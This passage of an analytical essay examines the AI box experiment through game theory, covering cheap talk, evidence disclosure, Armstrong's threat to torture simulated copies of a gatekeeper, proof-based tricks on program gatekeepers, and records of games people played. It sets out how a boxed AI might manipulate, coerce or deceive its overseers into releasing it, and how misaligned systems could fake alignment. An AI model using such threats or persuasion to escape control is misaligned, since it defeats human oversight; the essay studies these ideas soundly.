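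The gatekeeper may hold different beliefs about the AI after different conversations. If the gatekeeper is rational and understands how both kinds of AI behave, those beliefs must average out to the prior p, with each conversation weighted by how often it occurs. If p is below the release threshold, the gatekeeper's belief must therefore be below it after at least one conversation, and the gatekeeper then refuses. Since all the conversations have the same probability of release, the gatekeeper refuses after all of them. If p is above the threshold, the same reasoning shows that the gatekeeper always releases the AI.

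The decision therefore depends on the prior, and talk cannot change it. The exception is a prior exactly at the threshold, where releasing and refusing are equally good and the gatekeeper may do either or toss a coin. Even then, the AI has the same chance of release in every conversation that occurs. The AI's words can still be informative. With a threshold of 99 per cent, a gatekeeper who starts at 95 per cent might finish one conversation at 92 and another at 97, learning something from each but refusing after both.

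*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) proves a more general version for senders who care only about what the receiver does. In one example, a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass a reform. If only one reform is available, neither can do better than if the think tank had said nothing.

The think tank can gain when there are two reforms. Suppose one is good and the other bad, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 per cent sure it is good. The think tank values the second reform at 2, the first at 1 and no reform at 0. It recommends the second whenever that is the good one, and also one third of the time when it isn't. When the think tank recommends the second, the lawmaker is exactly 75 per cent sure of it and passes it half the time. When it recommends the first, it is always correct, and the lawmaker always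 passes that reform. Either recommendation is worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to depart from this plan, and it does better than the 0 it would get by keeping quiet.

An AI might use talk in this way if the gatekeeper could release it into several places, each safe for a different kind of AI. But the protocol gives the gatekeeper one decision about one AI, and an unfriendly AI is not safe anywhere, so the relevant case is the one with a single reform.

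With the numbers used earlier, and only release or permanent confinement to choose from, a gatekeeper who is 95 per cent confident that the AI is safe should refuse for the full two hours, and one who is 99.5 per cent confident should open the box before the AI types anything. The conversation doesn't affect the decision in either case. The answer depends entirely on the prior and the payoffs, and the protocol sets neither, as Normal_Anomaly found.

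When only the gatekeeper and the AI are involved, listening can't harm an ideal gatekeeper, because they can always act as if they had heard nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games with a third party, an attacker, in which a defender does worse on average because an AI is informed and able to communicate. If the AI could commit beforehand to revealing nothing, the defender would do as well as with no AI.

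### Evidence, reluctance and commitment

The result depends on the AI being free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into cheap-talk models, which began with Crawford and Sobel, and models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If the AI could not lie, its statements could be enough for the gatekeeper to decide whether to release it.

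*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could contain any number of apples up to 100. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like, as long as it is true. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the statement, so the seller may as well tell them the exact number.

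Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and derives it for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. Likewise, if a friendly AI could prove that it was friendly, a gatekeeper should refuse to release an AI that offers no proof. This reasoning fails if a friendly AI might be unable to prove it, because an AI that offers no proof could then be friendly or unfriendly.

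Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer takes this into account. A guard who can read only a thousand lines out of a million is in much the same position, and should ask how good an unfriendly AI's best thousand lines would look.

Grossman's diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight and take the stone back if it turns out lighter. This works because the buyer can check the claim after the sale and the seller will still be there to pay. A guard who discovers after the release that the AI was unfriendly can't get a refund from anyone. The guard therefore has to be able to check evidence about an AI while it is still in the box, a much stronger requirement than Grossman needed for diamonds or apples.

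Checkable evidence also changes when refusing is sensible. Milgrom's sales game has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom rejects it as unreasonable because a buyer who received a precise and truthful report would not ignore it. With cheap talk, ignoring the sender is reasonable. A gatekeeper below the threshold can therefore repeat one sentence for two hours without making a mistake, but only as long as the AI can offer nothing the gatekeeper could check.

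Under the protocol, the gatekeeper has very little evidence that the AI can be trusted. The simulated cancer cure shows only that the AI is capable. The AI player may specify how the AI was built, but the gatekeeper may reply, in Yudkowsky's words, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out." The rules also free the AI player from "all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument", so the gatekeeper can't rely even on an ordinary reluctance to lie. If the AI player is portraying an honest AI, the gatekeeper has no way of knowing it. Yudkowsky even provides for a telephone call in which the AI player steps outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty, and the gatekeeper is to treat that as possibly another tactic.

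The derivation also assumed that a friendly AI wants to get out. One that shared the guard's values and knew it was friendly would want that, since its release would be good for everyone. But a friendly AI might be unsure that it was friendly, and might prefer to stay in until somebody had checked. If friendly AIs asked to stay and unfriendly ones asked to leave, the guard could tell them apart by their requests.

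But the guard could not use the answer to decide whether to release the AI. Once asking to stay became a way of getting out, unfriendly AIs would ask to stay too. And if the guard always refuses an AI that asks to leave, an unfriendly one has no particular reason to reveal itself by asking.

What an AI tolerates might be better evidence than what it asks for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that a badly aligned system loses more than a well aligned one when a human overrides its choices, so a system's willingness to seek human input may signal its alignment. Counting the requests would not be enough, because a misaligned system could ask for input when it had little to lose and act unsupervised when it had more. Long confinement has a similar problem, because an unfriendly AI with the whole world to gain might wait ten years as patiently as a friendly one.

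In the experiment, the AI player can make the AI wait by typing one line. The player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI, so they want release whichever kind of AI they are portraying, as the cheap-talk result assumes.

The result also does not apply to a sender who commits in advance to what it will reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but by law must report the full result. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50 per cent and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing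 that 70 per cent are innocent.

Suppose that an AI's makers want it released and must choose a test before anyone knows whether it is friendly, then publish the result whatever it is. The gatekeeper is initially 95 per cent confident that the AI is friendly and has a release threshold of 99 per cent. The best test for the makers passes every friendly AI and about 19 per cent of unfriendly ones. A pass raises the gatekeeper's confidence to exactly 99 per cent, where they are indifferent between releasing the AI and keeping it boxed. If they release it when indifferent, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, it gets out about 96 per cent of the time. With cheap talk, the same gatekeeper would never have released it.

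The gatekeeper gains nothing from this, because the expected gain from friendly AIs and the expected loss from unfriendly ones are both 9.5. The judge gains nothing either, because the verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everybody. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks Bayesian persuasion as the most trustworthy form of communication, followed by verifiable disclosure and then cheap talk. That seems too generous to Bayesian persuasion. Commitment makes the prosecutor's reports honest, but the judge would have gained far more from rules like Grossman's for sellers, under which the whole truth comes out. The gatekeeper should try to choose the test, as the guard did in the earlier example, where testing was worth 7.56.

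The protocol also rules out commitment. The AI player makes up each result when the gatekeeper asks for it and can tailor it to the conversation so far. A promise at the start to report every result truthfully would be another message the gatekeeper could not check.

### A box that can never open

If the prior is below the threshold and nothing can raise it, the solution is never to release the AI. One might object that this is a poor solution, because Person1 boxed the AI only to find out whether it was safe to release. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) makes much the same point as Fabulich's remark about the space heater, that complete isolation could mean giving up the AI's potential benefits.

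A boxed AI may be useful even if it is never let out. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers boxed systems that only answer questions. It assumes that the system's main goal is to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to escape, yet it still proposes two methods for getting safe and useful answers. If methods like these work, B is greater than zero and the case for opening the box is weaker. However, the methods restrict how people use the system, and a free two-hour conversation with the gatekeeper does not obviously fit within those restrictions.

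The objection also confuses a policy of never opening the box with a policy of never opening it because of what the AI says. The cheap-talk result supports only the second, which leaves the makers free to open the box after a test they designed themselves, or once they understand how the system works. Even bortels, who holds that the AI's words are irrelevant, lists among the possible benefits of boxing that the AI might eventually provide a safe way to release it, with proofs that people can follow. Those proofs would matter a great deal, but only because people could check them without trusting the AI.

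The objection does succeed against the protocol as a model of a sensible laboratory. Yudkowsky gives one gatekeeper the power and the right to release the AI, but no evidence about its friendliness except what the AI player supplies. A laboratory that worked like this would never open the box if the prior probability that the AI is friendly was too low, and would have had no reason to close it if the prior was high enough. Whoever gave the gatekeeper this job is at fault, but a gatekeeper whose prior is below the threshold is still right to refuse.

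### Gatekeepers who make mistakes

All of this assumes a gatekeeper who never reasons badly. Kamenica (2019) says in a review of Bayesian persuasion that this work deals with decision makers who understand how their information was generated and respond to it rationally. Laboratory subjects do not quite behave this way. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, receivers relied on senders' messages more than the theory allows.

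The senders also told those receivers more of the truth than the theory predicts, so the receivers were not simply gullible. Their trust did them little harm, and average payoffs were close to the predicted ones. A gatekeeper could not expect the same honesty from an unfriendly AI that sends whatever message works best.

This affects what a gatekeeper who knows they are fallible should do, though it doesn't affect the solution on the puzzle reading. Suppose such a gatekeeper starts out 95 per cent sure that the AI is friendly and after two hours feels 99.9 per cent sure. How much that feeling counts as evidence depends on how often friendly and unfriendly AIs would each produce it. If both are equally good at making people feel sure, the gatekeeper should still be 95 per cent sure. The gatekeeper should reach the 99 per cent threshold only if a friendly AI would produce that feeling more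 than five times as often as an unfriendly one, even though the unfriendly one is trying just as hard.

Unlike an ideal gatekeeper, a fallible one therefore has a good reason to decide beforehand and stick to the decision, but they will then also reject good arguments. An ideal reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they can learn nothing from an argument unless it contains new facts. A real person may have misjudged G or L, or made an error in the calculation. If the AI points out that error, they can check it themselves, whatever the AI's motives.

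The natural way to check this kind of argument is to ask someone outside the conversation. The protocol doesn't allow the gatekeeper player to talk to real friends, though the gatekeeper may make up advice from imaginary ones and demand that the AI refute it.

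## Threats, simulated copies and claimed proofs

Cheap talk doesn't change the gatekeeper's payoffs, but a threat the AI can carry out does, because it makes refusing worse for the gatekeeper. In February 2010 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong posted a puzzle on LessWrong about a threat that needs only a text channel. The AI tells a gatekeeper named Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each of them for what will feel like a thousand years. It adds that every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and share all his experiences since, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

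Most people who replied thought Dave should refuse, but they disagreed about why. One complained that the others had started by asking how to justify keeping the AI in, when they should have asked what would follow from each choice.

### The chance of being a copy

Suppose the AI is running N copies of Dave, and that neither Dave nor any copy can tell from what he sees or remembers whether he is the original. One common rule is that he should consider himself equally likely to be any of the N + 1, which makes his chance of being a copy N/(N + 1). With one copy that chance is a half, and with 999 copies it is 99.9 per cent. With three million copies, his chance of being the original is about one in three million. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this rule in 2004 using a similar story, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless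 it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

The rule is less helpful if Dave doubts that the copies exist. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is running a million of them. If he holds that figure fixed, his chance of being a copy is just under 0.1 per cent. But he could also reason that if the copies exist, a million and one people are in his position instead of one, so being in that position is evidence for the copies. There are then a thousand expected copies for each original, and his chance of being a copy is 1000/1001, or about 99.9 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right, so the puzzle has no agreed answer even before Dave considers what to do.

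### Taking the threat at face value

Suppose torturing one copy counts as a loss of 1 and releasing the AI counts as a loss of 990, the earlier figure for a disaster. There are 999 copies, and Dave is sure that the AI will do as it says.

In causal decision theory, the rational choice is the act with the best effects. If Dave is a copy, refusing gets him tortured, and agreeing does no harm because a copy has no box to open. If he is the original, agreeing causes the disaster. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, and agreeing has an expected loss of 0.001 × 990 = 0.99. Agreeing has the slightly smaller loss, so he lets the AI out. With three million copies, he would let it out even if the disaster were two million times as bad as the torture of one copy.

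This calculation treats Dave's answer as independent of everyone else's, although the copies think exactly as he does. If he agrees, the original agrees too and the box opens. Under evidential decision theory, which accounts for this, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Agreeing means a certain loss of 990, while refusing means that all 999 copies refuse and the AI tortures them, for a loss of 999. If Dave cares about every copy, he still releases the AI, and both losses are just a thousand times what they were before. If he cares only about the disaster and his own torture, he refuses.

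Another member proposed a version aimed at evidential reasoners. The AI will make copies of Dave only if he refuses, and will torture them whatever they answer. On causal theory, Dave can't protect himself by agreeing, because if he is a copy the AI will torture him anyway. On evidential theory, refusing suggests that the original refused too, that the AI therefore made copies, and that Dave is probably one of them. Agreeing suggests that the AI made no copies, so an evidential reasoner who feared his own torture above everything would agree.

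### Choosing a policy

Many of the replies relied on two theories that people on LessWrong were then developing, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent following either theory chooses as if it were deciding for every accurate copy or prediction of itself. An agent following the updateless theory also picks a policy for all situations in advance and keeps to it.

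If the AI can copy Dave, it can find out how he responds to threats before it makes one. If his policy is to give in, the AI threatens him and gets out, for a loss of 990. If his policy is to refuse, a threat gains the AI nothing, so it has no reason to make one and the loss is zero. One member wrote that he will never find himself in such a situation because he always presses the reset button in them.

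Dave may still have reason to stick to this policy after the threat arrives, even though it seems to have failed to deter the AI. The Dave reading the threat may be a copy that the AI is using to predict the original. In that case, his refusal could persuade the AI not to threaten the original at all.

The argument assumes that the AI threatens people only when it expects to gain. Let e be the probability that it threatens someone who will refuse anyway, through error or spite, and carries out the threat. With 999 copies, the policy of refusing has an expected loss of 999e, which is less than 990 unless e is above about 99 per cent. With three million copies, the expected loss is 3,000,000e, and refusing is better only if e is below about one in 3,000. So if Dave cares about the copies, he has to be very confident that the AI is rational in the way the argument requires.

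One participant pointed out that a rational AI might also commit itself to threatening everybody, whatever their policy, and that the advantage would then go to whichever side made its commitment known first. Dave could refuse to look at the evidence of the AI's commitment. The AI could have committed itself to punishing that refusal too, but Dave would then need a reason to believe in this second commitment without looking at the evidence for it.

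Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that one should ignore blackmail and accept offers that benefit both sides, but he said he didn't know how to derive this because it depended on unfinished parts of the theory. One unfinished part is how to tell a threat from an offer. If an AI tortures people because it enjoys doing so, and will stop in return for something it wants more, both sides gain from the deal. If it started the torture to get something in return for stopping, the same deal is blackmail. Some participants wanted to compare each proposal with what would happen if the two sides left each other alone. Others saw no reason to prefer that baseline, since a promise to make 100 paperclips can equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could.

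### Doubts about the story

Other replies questioned whether the AI could do what it threatens. It knows Dave only through a text terminal, which gives it very little information for copying his mind, and running millions of minds at high speed would take enormous computing power. Dave can't rule out being a copy by checking his memories, because an inaccurate copy wouldn't know what the real Dave remembers. But inaccurate copies would also predict Dave's behavior poorly. If the AI can't predict him, the policy argument is weaker too, because the AI may threaten him without knowing that he would refuse.

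The AI also gains nothing by torturing anyone after a refusal, and the torture would take computing power that it could use for its next attempt. Armstrong tried to solve this problem by adding a case in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. The threat is then credible but strange, because an AI that people knew to be trustworthy could simply promise to behave well after its release, and a threat of mass torture is strong evidence that it would behave badly.

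Some replies put more weight on the fact that a copy can't open the box, and concluded that if Dave is a copy, he should answer as the original would. They are right that a copy's decision doesn't affect the fate of the world, but the copy still has its own torture to consider. The causal calculation above already accounts for both.

In the most inventive reply, Dave resolves that if he ever builds a friendly AI, it will simulate a vast number of people in his present situation and reward the ones who refuse. If it would make a billion copies and the boxed AI would make a million, he is about a thousand times as likely to be rewarded as tortured. By this method of counting, Dave's best choice depends on which side can credibly promise more copies.

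The gatekeeper player needs none of these replies, because the AI player is human and cannot copy anyone. Only the gatekeeper character has to wonder whether he is a copy inside the box. If the experiment is a roleplaying exercise, it matters whether the threat would frighten a guard enough to make him give in. A guard might well smash the computer with a hammer, as one member said he would, without settling any question in decision theory.

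### One message

Yudkowsky later proposed a harder game for the AI player, without the rule that the gatekeeper must keep talking. *AI box*, a LessWrong thread about this variant, gives the rules. The gatekeeper player can win at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence, short enough for a single chat message, and send it before the gatekeeper can type anything. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but thought he had a decent chance of winning against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

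A gatekeeper player who only wants to win can do so by typing the two words. Telling friends in advance also makes the policy public, in line with the argument against threats. But a public policy deters threats less here, because an AI that expects to be destroyed whatever it types loses nothing by making one.

The story needs a reason for the gatekeeper to read the message at all. One participant in the thread, who judged many of the suggested messages and destroyed most of the AIs behind them, argued that a program could delete the AI automatically, so using a person makes sense only if somebody wants the AI to have some chance of being spared. Another suggested that the AI might have a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything the gatekeeper holds dear and an 80 per cent chance of providing something useful. A third remarked that without a possible benefit like this, a rock could play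 the gatekeeper and always win.

The participant who destroyed most of the AIs started by putting the chance that any given AI was friendly at perhaps 1 per cent, and destroyed every one whose message didn't raise that estimate. Someone objected that an attempt at manipulation shouldn't count against an AI if friendly and unfriendly ones would be equally likely to try it. The participant agreed that the estimate wouldn't change in that case, but destroyed such an AI anyway because 1 per cent was too low to justify sparing it.

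### A proof that the gatekeeper will give in

One of the messages suggested in *AI box* announced a proof that the gatekeeper would let the AI go. Its author relied on the protocol's rule about test results, arguing that if the gatekeeper has to accept a simulated cancer cure, they also have to accept the proof as correct. On this argument, destroying the AI would make a correct proof false, which is impossible.

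A member called Vladimir replied that the truth of such a proof is "something I control. I can make it wrong." The proof's conclusion is that the gatekeeper releases the AI. If the gatekeeper refuses, that conclusion is false, so the proof must contain a bad step or a false premise, and the gatekeeper doesn't have to accept it. Suppose a friend proves from a woman's habits that she will order the fish, and shows her the proof before the waiter comes. If she then orders soup, the proof's premise that she always orders fish was false.

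The proof's author answered, in the voice of the AI, that people are subject to cause and effect like everything else, so if the AI can prove that a dropped ball will fall, it can prove that the gatekeeper will release it. Unlike the ball, the gatekeeper reads the proof, and their choice, even if it is fully determined, depends partly on how they respond to what they read. If they would respond by refusing, the AI can't show them a correct proof that they will release it. Vladimir suggested doing the opposite of whatever such a proof predicts, since nobody can show a correct one to someone who reliably does that.

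The thread also describes a subtler trap for a gatekeeper that is a badly designed computer program. Suppose the program releases the AI whenever it reads a valid proof that releasing it leads to a better outcome than refusing. The AI offers a proof that if the program releases it, the world ends, and that if the program refuses, something even worse happens. The program accepts the proof and releases the AI. The proof is valid only because the program acts on it. In formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so because the program never refuses, the statement about refusing is true whatever refusing would actually have led to.

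The program errs by acting on a proof its opponent chose instead of searching systematically for its own. A person would ordinarily take "if I refuse" to be about what would happen if they did refuse, and would not be satisfied by a statement that is true only because they gave in. But how to define that ordinary "if" formally was an open problem, and the commenter who described the trap wondered whether something vaguely similar might work on a human gatekeeper.

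The dispute over the protocol had a simpler answer. The rule lets the AI player supply the results of "any simulated test of the AI", and typing "AI DESTROYED" is not such a test. The gatekeeper player has to accept that the character has a cure for cancer, but does not have to make the character act on it. Vladimir also asked in what sense an AI that could make any statement true would still be in a box.

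### Alexei's rule

Other would-be gatekeepers worried about the same loophole. In *AI box experiment*, a LessWrong post asking whether people still wanted to play, one thought the AI player could announce that five billion years had passed and that the gatekeeper now understood how minds work. The gatekeeper would then have to open the box, perhaps twenty seconds into the game. This person did not want to lose a bet that way, but was very interested in playing anyone who could win long before even "trans-humans" understood everything the AI does.

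In 2013 a player called Alexei raised the problem before a paid game against Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who had played the AI in earlier games. Tuxedage reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that Alexei feared the AI could produce a mathematical algorithm that "absolutely compels you" to release it, and that the rules would oblige him to obey. He also worried that the AI player could largely invent the backstory. If the backstory included impossibly thorough safety precautions by the AI's makers, Alexei thought he might have to let it out.

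He did not need to worry about the algorithm, because only a voluntary release counts and announcing that something compels the gatekeeper has no effect. His concern about the backstory was justified if he meant to decide as a rational guard would. A player who can stipulate that the safety work was flawless can raise the probability that the AI is friendly above any release threshold short of certainty, and the guard should then open the box.

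The two players first tried to fix the facts in advance, such as by making the AI a computer that the gatekeeper had found in the desert. This grew into what Tuxedage calls "a monstrous web of rules", and they settled on a single amendment that let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI, decide what was true in the story. Under this rule, Alexei kept the AI in the box. He could declare that the makers had ignored safety, so that the AI was almost certainly unfriendly. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed in the box, he could reply that in this world nobody dies.

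The original rules let the AI player try to stipulate facts that made release correct. The amendment closed this loophole by letting Alexei stipulate facts that made refusal correct, but a puzzle whose solver can change the facts has no determinate answer either. Normal_Anomaly's advice to agree on the history and the probabilities beforehand would have taken this power from both players, but Alexei and Tuxedage had abandoned that approach as unworkable.

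Stipulating a cure for cancer does little harm to the game, because the guard's decision depends on the cure working, and neither player needs to know how to make it. Stipulating a persuasive argument is different. Person2 had claimed that a transhuman AI could find words that would change the guard's mind, and a player who types that such words exist only repeats that claim. Somebody has to produce the argument on either reading, so that others can check its steps if the experiment is a puzzle, or so that the gatekeeper player can read and respond to it if the experiment is roleplay. If the AI player merely announces that the guard found the argument convincing, nobody has persuaded anyone, much as when a tabletop gamer rolls dice to see whether a character's speech succeeds.

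## What happened in the games people played

In several games the AI player wrote something that got the AI released, but hardly anyone outside those games has read it. The table lists games that at least one participant has described publicly, along with a long series that Justin Corwin ran.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper player | Length | Money | The AI | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | – | $10 | Got out | Secret |
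| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | About 4 hours | $20 | Got out | Secret |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | – | Thousands of dollars | Got out | Secret |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | – | Thousands of dollars | Stayed in | Secret |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | – | Thousands of dollars | Stayed in | Secret |
| – | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | No limit | – | Got out of many | – |
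| January 2012 | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | – | Forum karma only | Stayed in | – |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong member | – | – | Stayed in | Private |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | – | Stayed in | Private |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | – | – | Got out | Private, but a third person read it |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | 2 h 30 min | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Stayed in | Private |
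| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | 5 hours | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Stayed in | Private, but Alexei read it |
| 2013 or later | A LessWrong member | Anonymous | 2 h 20 min | – | Stayed in | – |
| Spring 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2 h 32 min | – | Got out | Published, with a gap |
| 2015 or later | Double | DaemonicSigil | AI player forfeited | None | Stayed in | Extracts |
| Early 2024 | Ra | datawitch | About 4 hours | None | Got out | Private |

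Leaving Corwin aside, six of these games ended in release and nine did not, including one that Normal_Anomaly called inconclusive. The list is incomplete because Tuxedage claims three wins and three losses, but his posts describe only two wins, one of them as the gatekeeper.

Corwin's series is the largest and the hardest to interpret. As LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* notes, he approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's posts, warning that the memory was extremely fallible, recalled a series in which everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman. Another reader identified it as Corwin's. Even if the memory is accurate, the people Corwin approached may never have claimed that nobody could persuade them, so their decisions to release the AI are weak evidence about people who do make that claim.

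"Stayed in" also covers some odd results. In the game that lasted two hours and twenty minutes, the AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, constant video from people's phones, and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere. The AI still lost because only a voluntary release counts as a win under the protocol, although a guard who had agreed to all that would in effect have released it.

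A release can be just as misleading. Double, in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, describes an attempt that depended on the rule that a gatekeeper must keep reading. Commenters objected that a real guard would have turned away and called for the AI to be shut down. Double replied that they had wanted to win, and that no rule forbade going against the spirit of the game. DaemonicSigil, the gatekeeper who won, guessed that the same approach would have worked on 15 per cent of LessWrong members. Such a release would have been listed in the table beside McFadzean's, but it would have been no evidence of how real guards would behave.

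Language models have been awkward players so far. In October 2025 an experimenter assigned instances of Anthropic's model Claude the roles of a boxed superintelligence and a researcher who talks to it. In one transcript, Claude objected to the setup instead of playing its role, so that game produced no result, whether it is read as a logic puzzle or a roleplaying exercise.

### A gatekeeper who thought losing was impossible

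datawitch, a software engineer, gives the fullest account of losing from the gatekeeper's side in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. When Ra, who lived in the same house, proposed a game, datawitch saw no reason to spend two hours on a certain outcome. A superintelligence might manage something strange, but not a somewhat cleverer-than-average human. It took datawitch a few minutes to realise that Ra seriously expected to win.

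datawitch's confidence came from the rule about dropping out of character. If Ra produced a flawless argument, datawitch would admit that it was right and keep the AI in anyway. This was the dominant strategy in the game between the players, and datawitch knew it.

datawitch and Ra played by text from separate rooms. datawitch was nervous beforehand, mostly because Ra's confidence suggested that Ra knew something. After about four hours, datawitch typed the words that released the AI, pushed the keyboard away and lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door. The game felt like having "run a social marathon", and part of datawitch still could not believe it had happened.

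datawitch and Ra had dropped the handicap because $20 meant nothing to datawitch and Ra could not afford a sum that did. datawitch says they both still took the game seriously. One commenter argued that a gatekeeper who knows a legal way to win and chooses not to use it is arguably playing in bad faith, and that an honest report should say whether breaking character was off limits. datawitch answered that breaking character was allowed and had been the main plan.

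The plan to keep refusing would have worked as well in the fourth hour as in the first, but by then datawitch was no longer willing to refuse, much as Person2 had predicted.

Someone later asked datawitch whether the same approach would work a second time, with full knowledge of the first game and time to prepare. datawitch thought it would, and sooner. datawitch described the experience as being hacked, and agreed that the flaw Ra had exploited was at least common. This suggests that datawitch expected the approach to work again because of that flaw, rather than because it was as convincing as a proof.

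SoundLogic reacted differently. When asked whether they stood by releasing Tuxedage's AI, SoundLogic was unsure at first, then said no "after a fair bit of thought". They had been willing to release the AI for quite a while, so the decision wasn't a momentary lapse. If Tuxedage had shown SoundLogic the correct answer to a puzzle, reflection should have confirmed it.

The lengths in the table show that some gatekeepers released the AI when they could already have won. datawitch could have declared victory at any time after the second hour, and McFadzean probably could have too. pinkgothic told Tarwedge at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. Tarwedge planned to run down the clock and did, but then released the AI about two minutes after the deadline without having looked at the time.

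So in all three games that ended in a release and whose length we know, the gatekeeper had apparently already won before letting the AI out. Tuxedage thinks Alexei might also have let it out if he had not had to leave after two and a half hours. Extra time is not enough by itself, since the anonymous gatekeeper held out for five hours, and three games is a very small sample. Still, all three gatekeepers who released the AI seem to have come to care about something besides winning, and the solution to the game between the players no longer described what they were doing.

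### Why the logs are secret

Yudkowsky made secrecy a condition of his first game. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he recalls telling his opponent that, if he won, he didn't want to deal with people who said they "would have done it differently". In July 2002 he added, perhaps as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer, so the phrase suggests a single appeal that works on everybody. He later lost two games, which makes it hard to believe he had one. He eventually hinted only that he had done it "the hard way", with no special trick and no bribe.

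In the forum thread *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) asked how good an argument could be if the person using it would not make it public. Arepo reasoned that the argument either suited only the person who heard it or was general. The first seemed unlikely, because Yudkowsky could learn so little about that person. If the argument was general, other people could criticise and improve it. Arepo added that newcomers who wanted to play could decide for themselves whether to read it first.

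DanielLC, another member, replied that readers would prepare for the published argument and think they were safe. If Yudkowsky listed every approach he knew but missed one, people would be unprepared for it without realizing it. This is a fair point about overconfidence, but the same reasoning would also count against ever publishing a weakness in a lock.

The solution to a puzzle still works after it is published. If Yudkowsky had proved to Russell that a rational gatekeeper should open the box, the proof would have worked just as well on Zero Powers, the list member who asked to read the conversations. Yudkowsky could have asked anyone who said "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" which step was wrong. But he worried about that reaction because he expected the conversation to look weaker from outside than it had felt to the gatekeeper, which is a reason to doubt that he had solved a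 puzzle.

A valid argument can persuade only one person if it starts from something only that person believes, so the right answer for Russell might not work for McFadzean. Arepo doubted that an AI player could learn enough about a gatekeeper to tailor an appeal to them, but Ra shared a house with datawitch and knew them well. datawitch added that an AI would also know someone well if it could read years of their private chats.

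Secrecy also affects how people play. datawitch kept the secrecy rule because it was the default, but later came to support it, having said things in the game that they would not want on LessWrong. datawitch thought the conversation would have been different without the promise of privacy. A commenter added that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a huge incentive to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the sucker who let the AI out.

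They are probably right, but this makes private games worse simulations. A guard in a laboratory would presumably know that colleagues could read the whole conversation, and the fear of looking like a sucker would help that guard refuse to let the AI out. A private game removes that fear.

The anonymous gatekeeper of September 2013 had a different advantage. Tuxedage had written at length about his earlier games, though he hadn't published the logs, and the gatekeeper used those posts to recognise his tactics. Both of them thought the gatekeeper might well have lost otherwise. An AI player who wants to keep winning therefore has a good reason not to discuss past games, but an institution guarding a real AI would give its guards every log it could find.

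Tuxedage then announced that he would not reveal his logs at any price. A reader said this sounded like another box experiment, with the logs in the box, and Tuxedage offered to play it for his usual fee.

### The logs that came out

Some pairs of players have agreed to publish their logs, including MileyCyrus and Dorikka, whose game is listed on LessWrong Wiki. Members who discussed the published logs found most of them boring and could not recall one in which the gatekeeper had lost. This may be because AI players who win want to keep their methods secret for future games, whereas gatekeepers who win have no method to protect except refusing and may want to boast.

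pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published a log that ends in release. It has a gap, because pinkgothic forgot to record the session and Tarwedge's computer restarted in the middle of it. The two of them reconstructed the missing part from memory soon afterwards.

Before the game, Tarwedge put pinkgothic's chance of winning at zero, since he meant to keep the AI in by any means. He gave a real boxed AI a 25 per cent chance against him and an 80 per cent chance against the average person. After the game, he raised those figures to 90 and 100 per cent, and gave pinkgothic a 75 per cent chance against the average person.

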